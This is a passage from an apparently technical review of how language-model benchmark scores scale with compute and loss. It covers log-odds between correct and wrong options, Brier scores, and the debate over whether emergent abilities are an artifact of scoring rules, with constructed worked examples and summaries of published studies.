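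Independence is a strong assumption, however. A model that begins to favor short options, or the letter A, will change its answers to many questions at once, and adding more questions of the same kind does not remove this shared shift. If the errors on any two questions had a correlation of 0.01, accuracy near 50% would have a random error of about 5 points even on an infinitely long test.

Direct forecasts of average accuracy suggest that a lot of the fluctuation does smooth out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this curve to their accuracy on each benchmark:

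−log(Q) = A ÷ Cᵅ

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for the benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The team fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

On ARC's Challenge set, where Schaeffer and colleagues had found that most questions lose their close relationship with compute, the average error was only 0.7 percentage points. Across twelve benchmarks it was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6, on a set of grade-school math problems with written answers. Most of the scores the team tried as stand-ins for accuracy, including log-likelihood and the Brier score averaged over a benchmark, explained more than 95% of the variation in average accuracy.

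These forecasts succeeded under favorable conditions. All the models had the same architecture, and those behind the main forecasts shared the same mixture of training data. When fitting the curves, the team left out models that scored less than 5 points above guessing because their results were too noisy. The team also found that forecasts became reliable only above an amount of compute that differed between tasks. Averaging therefore helps most after an ability has begun to show in accuracy, which is too late for an evaluator trying to predict when it will first appear.

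Other collections of results are less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance followed a simple linear trend, after a suitable transformation, only 39% of the time. They predicted performance from pretraining loss instead of compute. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. A task that doesn't fit a straight line may still follow another curve, so 39% is not the share of tasks that are predictable. Still, the result shows that even a score averaged over many questions can depart from a simple trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which discusses this work, holds that carefully chosen scores can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

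### Limits of the correlation study

A score can correlate highly with compute and still be hard to forecast. Suppose the correct option's share in six models of increasing size is 0.250, 0.251, 0.252, 0.253, 0.254 and 0.900. The Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1, because every model scores higher than the one before, but nobody would have predicted the last score from the first five. Rank correlations cannot distinguish gradual improvement from a sudden jump. Pearson correlation would be below 1 for this series, but it would also be below 1 for a smooth curve that bends. The 90% figure for ARC therefore shows that log-likelihood usually improves in the expected order, but not how far in advance anyone could have predicted its value.

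A direct test would be a backtest, in which the largest models' results are forecast from those of the smaller models alone and then compared with the actual results. Schaeffer and colleagues did not run one, and they acknowledge that their analysis uses the scores of whole model families at once. They add that a useful predictive model should identify well in advance where accuracy or the Brier score will change.

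Each correlation also uses only 6 to 13 models or checkpoints. With six scores in random order, about 5% of questions would have a Spearman correlation above 0.75 by chance. A few unlucky results can also hide a real trend. Some of the questions that fall below 0.75 after dividing by the listed total may still improve with scale, but too slowly for so few scores to show it clearly.

The models were small even for their time, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. The last OLMo-7B checkpoint used the most compute, about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Applying the study's results to the frontier AI models mentioned in its title is therefore an extrapolation.

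All of the tests used log-likelihood scoring, so the results do not directly apply to tests in which models write out their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that similar steps separate the loss from the score in written-answer tests, but they leave the question to later work. Those tests have no fixed list of wrong options to normalize over, so any similar loss of correlation must arise in a different way.

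## Tracking the probability on each wrong option

An evaluator who keeps only a model's accuracy or Brier score can't tell later whether it improved because the correct option became more probable or because the most probable wrong option became less so. Since the wrong options cause the largest loss of correlation with compute, it makes sense to track the probability on each one.

### What to record

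The evaluation software already calculates a log-likelihood for every option in order to find the highest, so keeping all of them costs almost nothing. For MMLU it means 56,168 numbers per model. An evaluator can use them to calculate three quantities for each question:

- The listed total is the sum of the raw probabilities of all the options. It is low if the model expects some other text to follow the question.
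- The share of the strongest wrong option is the largest option share that any wrong answer has.
- The log-odds are the log-likelihood of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. At −0.69 the wrong option is twice as probable as the correct one, and at +0.69 it is half as probable.

Accuracy is the fraction of questions on which the log-odds are above zero. The log-odds are the same whether the evaluator uses raw probabilities or option shares, because dividing both probabilities by the same total leaves their ratio unchanged.

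A made-up question with four options shows how the three quantities respond to different changes. The correct option starts with a raw probability of 0.012, and the wrong options start with 0.020, 0.004 and 0.004.

| Change from the start | Listed total | Strongest wrong share | Log-odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.50 | −0.51 | wrong |
| All four options become five times as probable | 0.200 | 0.50 | −0.51 | wrong |
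| The correct option rises to 0.018 | 0.046 | 0.43 | −0.11 | wrong |
| The strongest wrong option loses half its probability to the other two wrong ones | 0.040 | 0.25 | +0.18 | right |

Accuracy would register only the last of these changes.

Across a benchmark, the distribution of log-odds is more useful than their average. Suppose two models both score 25% on a four-option test. The first has log-odds near −3 on most of the questions it gets wrong, so the leading wrong option is about 20 times as probable as the correct one. The second has log-odds near −0.2 on most of the questions it gets wrong, so a small improvement could correct many of them at once.

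Evaluators should store the uncorrected log-likelihoods and the length of each option, because a length correction can reverse the sign of the log-odds. Suppose the correct option has 30 characters and a log-likelihood of −9, and a wrong one has 10 characters and −5. The wrong option leads by 4 before correction, but the correct one leads after dividing by length, at −0.3 per character against −0.5. Corrections can differ even within a single study, as when Truong and colleagues divide the correct option's loss by its length in bytes but use characters to choose the model's answer.

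### An example with three model sizes

In the next constructed example, a question has two options and the same family of models answers it at three sizes.

| Model | Correct, raw probability | Wrong, raw probability | Listed total | Share of wrong option | Log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.67 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.60 | −0.41 | 0 |
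| Large | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.44 | +0.22 | 1 |

The large model assigns the correct option 50 times the probability that the small model does, and the wrong option 20 times. The correct option's log-likelihood therefore rises by 3.9 and the wrong option's by 3.0. Because most of the increase is common to both, the log-odds of the correct option over the wrong one rise by only 0.9.

The log-odds show that the correct option was already catching up in the medium model, whereas accuracy alone would suggest that the ability appeared suddenly in the large one. But the log-odds don't show exactly when the correct option will become the most probable. If the three sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the first two log-odds predicts −0.12 for the large model, which is still a wrong answer. A forecaster using this line would know that the answer was close to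 changing but would incorrectly predict that the large model gets it wrong.

### Right and wrong options rise together

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. On several benchmarks, the raw probability of the correct option had a strong positive relationship with the raw probabilities of the wrong ones, and both typically grew with compute. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability on the wrong options could vary by many orders of magnitude. If the correct option has a probability of 0.01, a wrong option at 0.1 makes the model's answer wrong, while one at 0.00001 is far less likely than the correct option.

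Some of this spread probably comes from wording. A long or oddly phrased wrong option gets a low probability from every model, and a forecaster can correct for a difference that is constant across models. The spread across a benchmark is therefore not enough to determine how well a curve for a single option would extrapolate.

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) expected larger models to assign lower probability to wrong options, since most of them are factually false. They tested this on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, using six sizes of Meta's open OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is lower for more probable text. The perplexity of both right and wrong options fell as the models grew. It even fell for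 sequences of random tokens. The researchers' explanation is that larger models are better at adapting their predictions to the preceding text, even when that text is noise.

The team also compared 12 tasks on which accuracy improved steadily with 6 on which it rose abruptly. On the abrupt tasks, accuracy climbed once the model's perplexity on general text fell below about 8. For the two largest models, the gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point. On the steady tasks, the average perplexities of right and wrong options separated only near the end, well after accuracy had begun to rise. Some of the progress on individual questions evidently doesn't show up in averages over all options, which is a good reason to calculate log-odds for each question.

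Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in an appendix to their 2022 paper, on three multiple-choice BIG-bench tasks that they considered emergent in LaMDA. The average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers moved together among the smaller models, then separated at about the scale where accuracy rose substantially. One of the tasks has only 32 questions, so its curves are noisy.

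This result looks impossible at first, because Wei and colleagues had divided the probabilities by the listed total, and shares that add up to 1 can't all rise. Their explanation is that larger models give less extreme probabilities. The average of a logarithm depends heavily on values near zero, so both averages can rise when those values become less common. Two constructed questions with two options each are enough to show it:

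| Model | Correct and wrong share, question 1 | Correct and wrong share, question 2 | Average log share, correct | Average log share, wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.99 | −2.31 | −2.31 | 50% |
| Larger | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.60 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 50% |

The larger model is less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its log loss still falls from 2.31 to 0.71, while the average log-odds are zero for both models and correctly show no gain. Wei and colleagues took the falling loss as evidence that small models improve at a task before their accuracy does. On these three tasks, some of that improvement may be lower overconfidence.

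The separation of right and wrong options is also weaker evidence about the cause of a jump than it looks. Accuracy can rise only if correct options overtake wrong ones on more questions, so a gap that opens at about the same time is nearly the same finding. A rise in the log-odds at smaller scales would be a useful warning, but neither team tested whether it could have predicted the separation from smaller models.

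### Why a higher listed total need not raise accuracy

When the listed options have a low total probability, the model may know the answer but word it differently. Holtzman, West and colleagues argued in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that this can make measured accuracy too low. For example, a model may divide its probability between "computer" and "PC" when only one of them is listed, leaving the listed answer with less probability than a wrong option.

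Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when such competition could change the answer. It cannot do so if

1 − listed total < raw probability of the leading option − raw probability of the runner-up.

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all went to "puddle", it would reach only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In the three-size example, the large model's correct option leads by only 0.01, while 0.91 of the probability goes to text that is not on the list, which could be more than enough to reverse the order. An evaluator can conclude that the model gave the correct wording more probability than the wrong one, but not that it gave the correct idea more probability.

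Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a higher total improves accuracy, using six models on MMLU and two other question sets. They varied the prompt format and gave between zero and eight worked examples. Listing the options under letters brought the total close to 100% for every model once the prompt included one example, but accuracy did not rise in the same way. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the average total and accuracy across prompts for four of the models.

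| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie, about 6.7 billion parameters | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| GPT-3 davinci, about 175 billion | 0.45 | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, 11 billion, trained to follow instructions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3 text-davinci-003, size unknown | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Curie did best with the prompts that gave it the lowest total. Those prompts contained only the question, which may suit a base model because they look most like ordinary text. The two models with correlations near 1 had probably learned to use a list of options during their later training.

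Another part of the experiment separates the two effects. On MMLU without worked examples, showing the models the options raised the average total probability on those options from 0% to 67%, while accuracy changed by only about 6 percentage points. Adding the question raised the total by about 3 more points and accuracy by about 12. Models can see from the list which answers are allowed, and seeing the question changes how they divide probability among those answers. Only that division affects accuracy.

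These comparisons show that a model can place almost all its probability on the listed options without becoming any better at choosing between them. They vary the prompt for a fixed model, so they do not measure how accuracy and the total probability on the listed options change together with scale.

### The trade-off between predictable and informative scores

The raw probability of the correct option is comparatively easy to predict, but it can rise merely because the model assigns more probability to every option. The log-odds between the correct and wrong options cancel that shared increase and determine which option the model picks. Changes in the log-odds are harder to predict because they are small differences between two large changes in log-probability.

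The choice of score can reverse a conclusion about scaling. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) examines retrieval, in which a model receives documents relevant to the question. It reports that on five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, retrieval improved the likelihood of the correct answer most in smaller models with less pretraining. On all six, however, it improved accuracy most in larger and more heavily trained models. The pattern changed once the score compared the options with each other, even before the step that picks a single answer. A developer who looked only at the correct option's likelihood would expect retrieval to matter less as models grow, even though it was improving their accuracy more.

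A developer choosing between data sets may still reasonably prefer raw probability, because it worked well for small models in the experiment by Magnusson and colleagues. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is close to a particular ability needs to compare the probability on the correct answer with the probability on the wrong options, even if that measure is noisier.

Correcting for how probable each option is without the question, as Holtzman and colleagues proposed, can help distinguish the two kinds of gain. Suppose a wrong option is three times as probable as the correct one without the question, but only 1.5 times as probable with it. The log-odds of the correct option go from −1.10 to −0.41, so the question moves them 0.69 towards the correct answer. If a larger model raises the probability of both options by the same factor, this shift stays the same. Wiegreffe and colleagues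 found that choosing answers by the corrected scores always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered it for the strongest models when the prompt did. The correction is therefore more useful as a diagnostic for full-text scoring than as a general replacement for accuracy.

Log-odds from different formats are not interchangeable either. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) compares asking a model for the answer with ranking declarative statements by their likelihood. Accuracy from ranking statements improved only gradually with model size and levelled off well below the best prompted results. Standard multiple-choice scoring by likelihood behaved much more like prompting. Slow improvement in one format is therefore weak evidence of slow improvement in another.

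In *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), adding options to a question improved the correct answer's score against a given wrong option. The paper tested lists of 2 to 35 options, using small models that read the question and all the options together. This is an effect of list length rather than model scale, but it means that evaluators should keep the list fixed when they compare log-odds between models.

### A scaling law for every wrong option

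Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the trade-off. Because the probabilities on right and wrong options rise together, it might be possible to fit a separate scaling trend to every wrong option on every question. A forecaster could then extrapolate the trends for all the options to a larger model and compare them to predict its answers. The team leaves this to future work, noting that the large spread makes it unclear whether such trends would extrapolate accurately.

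Nobody appears to have published a test of the idea in 2025 or 2026, although the search was limited and could have missed one. Truong and colleagues come closest because they model questions individually, but they do not fit a curve to each wrong option. The scores they describe are the correct option's loss, its probability, and the resulting accuracy.

Tracking every option is difficult because the forecasts must be precise. In the worked question from the background section, the correct option trails the leading wrong one by 0.2. If the forecast for each option has an independent random error of 0.5, the error in their difference is about 0.7, and the predicted answer is not much better than a coin toss. MMLU would need 56,168 curves, including those for the correct options, but fitting them would take very little computation compared with training a model.

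The common rise could make this easier, because anything that makes all the options more or less probable than expected will shift their forecast errors in the same direction, and those errors will partly cancel in the log-odds. If the two errors in the example had a correlation of 0.9, the error in the difference would fall from 0.7 to about 0.2. A forecaster who fits the options separately should therefore estimate how their errors move together, or fit the log-odds directly.

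Predicting the strongest wrong option adds its own bias. Suppose three wrong options will be equally probable in the larger model, and each forecast again has an independent error of 0.5. The highest of the three forecasts will be about 0.4 too high on average, because the forecaster has picked the largest error, and predicted accuracy will be too low. Following only the option that leads in small models would make predicted accuracy too high, because another wrong option may overtake it. For instance, small models that ignore a negation in a physics question may favor a different wrong answer from larger ones.

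Errors shared by all questions would also distort a forecast of average accuracy. If the true log-odds follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 50%. A forecast that puts the log-odds 0.2 too high on every question would predict 58%.

The most serious objection is that the probability of wrong text does not always follow a simple curve. Xia and colleagues generated passages to which a 125-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. Most of these passages were grammatical but made little sense. Early in training, models of every size assigned them increasing probability. The smallest model stayed at that stage, while larger ones later assigned them less. A plausible-sounding wrong answer could well behave the same way. A curve fitted only to small models would then predict that the wrong answer's probability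 keeps rising, and would miss the point at which the correct answer becomes more probable.

Predictions of single tokens in ordinary text were also irregular. Xia and colleagues grouped tokens by whether their predictions were still improving, had stopped changing or were getting worse, but these groups covered only about 60% of tokens. Some tokens became less probable during the training of larger models and then more probable again. An option often consists of only a few tokens, so averaging over them does little to smooth out these changes.

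These findings make it unlikely that one simple formula would work for every option, but they do not rule out useful forecasts for a whole benchmark. A fair test would be to fit each option's probability on small models, predict a larger model's accuracy before looking at its results, and compare the error with that of a curve fitted directly to average accuracy. The comparison matters most where the small models are still near chance. Krajewski and colleagues had to leave such models out of their direct forecasts, and per-option data would be worth the extra work if it made them usable.

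## Whether jumps disappear under continuous scores

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many reported jumps result from how researchers score answers. They proposed that a model's chance of getting each token right improves gradually with scale, but a harsh scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden. If so, rescoring the same answers with a gentler rule should make the jump disappear. Researchers have since tested this with the Brier score and other continuous scores, and some, but not all, of the jumps have disappeared.

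### How a scoring rule can create a jump

The argument starts from a model family whose loss per token falls along a power law as the number of parameters N grows, where c and α are constants and α is below zero:

loss = (N ÷ c)^α

probability of a correct token = exp(−loss)

Suppose an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

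accuracy ≈ (probability of a correct token)^L = exp(−L × loss)

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − probability of a correct token)

The last quantity is roughly the token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. In the constructed example below, answers have five tokens and the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

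| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability of a correct token | Accuracy | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.5 |

On a plot, accuracy would look like zero for the first two models and then rise sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. A small test makes this effect stronger. The smallest model has a 97% chance of getting none of 100 questions right, but it would get about three right out of 10,000. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo add that researchers have often tested too few large models to see the shape of the rise.

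Accuracy in this example rises steeply but predictably. Its negative logarithm halves each time (8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5), as the loss does. A forecaster who knew the formula and had a large enough test could have predicted the largest model's accuracy from the smaller models. Krajewski and colleagues later fitted a curve of the same form to real benchmarks.

The argument is less complete for multiple choice, where the model only has to pick one option. The Brier score removes the abrupt flip from wrong to right on a single question. But accuracy on a whole benchmark jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model scale, and right-or-wrong scoring doesn't make them do so.

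### GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models then available through OpenAI's API, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They showed each model two worked examples, then had it multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with size.

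The team then generated more test questions to measure very low accuracies. Every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula implies.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute this reading of the plots in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They see irregular steps in the edit-distance curves and point out that the plots for the larger test set have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look unremarkable. They also note that the team claimed a match with its formula without giving error bounds or statistical tests.

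The logarithmic axis is right for checking the formula, because the logarithm of accuracy changes regularly under the formula, but it is a poor guide to how suddenly a model became useful. The missing error bounds are a bigger problem. With only four models, and a 26-fold gap in size between the last two, many differently shaped curves would pass near the points.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one edit away, although it is wrong by 7,000. Edit distance can also improve when a model only learns to write the right number of digits. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei defended the earlier reports of emergence by arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. That is a good reason to report accuracy,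 but it doesn't justify ignoring edit distance in smaller models, where the aim is to find out whether their answers are getting closer to the right one.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues plotted performance on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers, using every score the benchmark provided. These included BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit to answers that differ from the expected one. The jump appeared under all of the scores, so they concluded that exact-match scoring could not fully explain it.

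The Stanford team's appendix partly explains this result. In its simulations, BLEU and one version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 5% to 10%. BLEU is based on matching sequences of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero. A score can therefore give partial credit and still change abruptly. For this reason, BLEU and ROUGE do not fully fit the label "continuous", although Berti and colleagues cite such tasks as examples of jumps under continuous scores. The appendix does not cover BLEURT, so part of the 2022 result remains unexplained.

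### The survey of BIG-bench scores

The second test asked where reported jumps occur. If they reflected real changes in the models, they should show up under every reasonable score for a task. The team rated each combination of task, score and model family with a measure from the original BIG-bench study:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) ÷ √(median of the squared steps between neighboring sizes)

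The sign is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst one. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scores showed possible emergence. In a list of jumps that Wei labelled by hand, only 4 of the 39 scores appeared, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy together accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

Berti and colleagues report that the team counted a combination as emergent only if it scored above 100, which they consider too strict. The published text defines the measure without stating a cut-off, so the figure of 100 rests on their account. They illustrate the objection with four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%:

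- The steps between neighboring models are 5, 10 and 70 points.
- The squares of these steps are 25, 100 and 4,900, with a median of 100, whose square root is 10.
- The gap between the highest and lowest results is 85 points, so the emergence score is 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5.

Four models that improved in equal steps would score 3. With the same 85-point gap, a score of 100 would require a median step of only 0.85 points, so performance would have to be almost constant across the smaller models. A cut-off of 100 would clearly miss some abrupt rises. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count as emergent, but their own example scores well below 20.

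The emergence score also does not involve a forecast, and no cut-off can fix that. In the example, the result doubles from 5% to 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expected another doubling would predict 40% and be wrong by 50 points. If the results were 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the same rule would predict the last one exactly. The score describes the shape of the curve, but a forecaster needs to know whether the next result could be predicted from those of the smaller models.

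The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used each score. If they used exact match and multiple-choice accuracy for most tasks, most reported jumps would occur under those two scores whatever the cause. The team responds that BIG-bench often applies several scores to one task, and that the jumps seem not to appear under the others. This helps, but eight of the 39 scores have names that refer to bias, stereotypes or fairness, and there is little reason to expect an ability to emerge under those.

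The team also warns about the number of comparisons. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations if every score applies to every task, although the team puts the total at about a million. Either way, some combinations will show a jump by chance, especially on tasks with few questions.

### LaMDA under the Brier score

The third test bears most directly on the Brier score. The team picked tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice accuracy and plotted the same models' Brier scores, which showed no jump. LaMDA was the only family with suitable outputs available through BIG-bench, so the evidence comes from four tasks. Berti and colleagues count only three, because in their view one of the tasks, matching Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump in accuracy.

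Du and colleagues argue that the test supports the opposite conclusion. The four tasks have 2, 2, 4 and 5 options. If the published scores are averages per option, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, based on the baselines worked out earlier. They find that only the largest LaMDA model does better than guessing. The smaller models' scores improved gradually, but only from worse than guessing towards the level of guessing.

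Du and colleagues assumed this averaging because the smallest model's score of about 0.25 on the proverbs task seemed too low for a sum over the options. Their reasoning is sound. Under the summed version, each wrong answer scores at least 0.5, so a model with an average of 0.25 must have answered at least half the questions correctly. That is implausible on a task that small models are supposed to fail. Still, the inference relies on scores read off a plot, and the paper does not confirm which formula it used.

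Other formulas can give the same baseline. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks models for their confidence in their chosen answer and scores only that probability. A model that guesses among four options and states 25% scores 0.1875, the same as under the per-option average, even though the score ignores its confidence in the other three options. Papers that rescore old results need to report the formula along with the numbers.

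If Du and colleagues are right about the baselines, the smaller LaMDA models had chance-level accuracy and Brier scores no better than guessing would give. The simplest explanation for the gradual improvement in their Brier scores is that the models became less overconfident. The smooth Brier curve would then be weak evidence that the ability itself was growing.

Du and colleagues show that the smaller models had not yet demonstrated the ability, but they do not show that the largest model jumped. A curve can cross the guessing baseline without changing direction, and if the smaller models' scores were already on a trend to fall below the baseline, a forecaster could have predicted the crossing.

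### What the Stanford team claims

The published version of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* makes a weaker claim than readers often attribute to it. The 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the version published at the NeurIPS conference calls it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". The NeurIPS version adds that nothing in the paper rules out emergent abilities in language models, and that PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla could not be tested for the paper because they were private. It also acknowledges that some jumps may come from the scoring and others from a real break in the scaling curve.

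The paper also reports experiments in which the team trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct images. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. But when the team counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can easily create a jump where none existed, but they don't show which of the published jumps arose that way.

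*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the stronger thesis. It presents the 2022 and 2023 positions side by side, and describes loss and token-level probability as following a smooth, predictable power law while accuracy jumps. The 2023 paper assumed the power law for illustration and stated that its argument did not require it.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, also ran the most direct test of the Brier score on a major benchmark. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text, using 3 trillion tokens for each of the two smaller models and 2.5 trillion for the largest. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, tested each checkpoint on twelve benchmarks, and plotted the results against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute.

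On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of grade-school math problems. All three model sizes began to improve at about the same loss.

The team then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score.

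| Score | Before the loss reaches about 2.2 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At the level of guessing | Rises |
| Probability of the correct option | At the level of guessing | Rises |
| Brier score (summed, lower is better) | Falls, but is no better than 0.75 | Falls below 0.75 |

The turning point is the same for all three metrics. Only the Brier score changes before it, and a model could produce that change by spreading its probability more evenly, without knowing any of the answers.

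The size of the test cannot explain the flat part of the curve. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the random error of an accuracy near 25% is about 0.4 percentage points, and even a modest gain would have been visible. C-Eval has 1,346 questions and an error of about 1.2 points, so a small improvement could more easily have gone undetected.

The team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, but none got far above chance on the four benchmarks, so the location of the threshold depends on checkpoints from just three training runs. Open models could not provide the missing evidence at the time, because the largest Pythia model did not beat chance on MMLU and Meta had not released intermediate checkpoints for its LLaMA models. Another possible explanation for the MMLU threshold is that the models were learning the answer format.

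#### Whether a bend is a jump

Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. They describe performance above the level of guessing as zero while the loss is above a threshold, and growing as the loss falls below it. This rule does not require a sudden jump, since performance can rise gradually from zero, giving the curve a bend at the threshold.

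The table illustrates the difference with made-up numbers. Accuracy stays at 25% until the loss falls to 2.2, then rises 5 percentage points for each further 0.1 drop in loss. The last column assumes that loss can never go below 1.7 and that each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining gap between the loss and 1.7.

| Loss | Accuracy | Compute, as a multiple of that at the threshold |
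|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 25% | 0.1 |
| 2.3 | 25% | 0.3 |
| 2.2 | 25% | 1 |
| 2.1 | 30% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 35% | 27 |
| 1.9 | 40% | 370 |

No step is larger than 5 points, so the rise isn't sharp. Yet a forecaster who had only the first three rows would predict 25% for all the others, and would be wrong by 5 points just after the bend and by 15 points at the end. Whether this counts as a jump depends on how far ahead the forecaster is predicting and how much uncertainty they allow for. After the bend, the forecaster could extend the line quite accurately.

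Plotting accuracy against loss instead of compute changes how steep the curve looks. In the table, accuracy rises linearly as loss falls past the threshold, but each further 5 points requires a larger multiple of compute than the last, so the curve would flatten out if plotted against the logarithm of compute. The sudden change in slope at the threshold would appear on either axis, as long as loss changes smoothly with compute.

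When Du and colleagues plotted their results against compute, models of different sizes followed different curves on most benchmarks, but when they plotted the results against loss, the models followed nearly the same curve. A rise between two models on a compute plot may therefore come partly from differences in how efficiently the developers used compute, and plotting against loss corrects for this.

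A developer can forecast the loss of a larger model, but can't turn that into a forecast of accuracy on a given test without knowing the test's threshold. Du and colleagues found theirs by training past it. Their threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own data and tokenizer, since both affect the loss. To compare models, they suggest measuring loss on a shared public text and correcting it for vocabulary size.

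Models with equal loss on the same text may still differ in ability. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which, after a change in the kind of data, two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on later tasks.

### Different random seeds

Nearly all the curves in this debate use one training run for each model size. A run depends partly on chance, because the model starts with random parameters and trains on the data in random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which first appeared in 2025, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same models to see how much the seed matters.

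In one experiment, researchers taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two separate groups, one that had learned to handle the longer numbers and one that had largely failed. In a similar counting task, some seeds produced a scaling curve with a sudden jump, and others produced one that rose almost in a straight line.

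As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high. The share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy rose gradually over the same sizes, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The main exception was the step from two to three layers, where successful runs appeared suddenly. The researchers interpret this as the minimum capacity for learning the task. Most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably larger.

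They also checked whether exact-match scoring caused the runs to fall into two groups. For each answer, they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over the test. This score changes continuously with the model's probabilities, but the two groups remained.

#### The same pattern on MMLU

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so for MMLU the team instead took an already trained model with 0.5 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture.

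- With 5% practice questions in the mixture, most runs scored near 0% on MMLU.
- With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%.

A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher in every run with the 10% mixture. The smaller model's runs with that mixture also formed two groups in negative log-likelihood, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The distribution of their losses on the training text had one peak, so nobody could have identified the failed runs from those losses.

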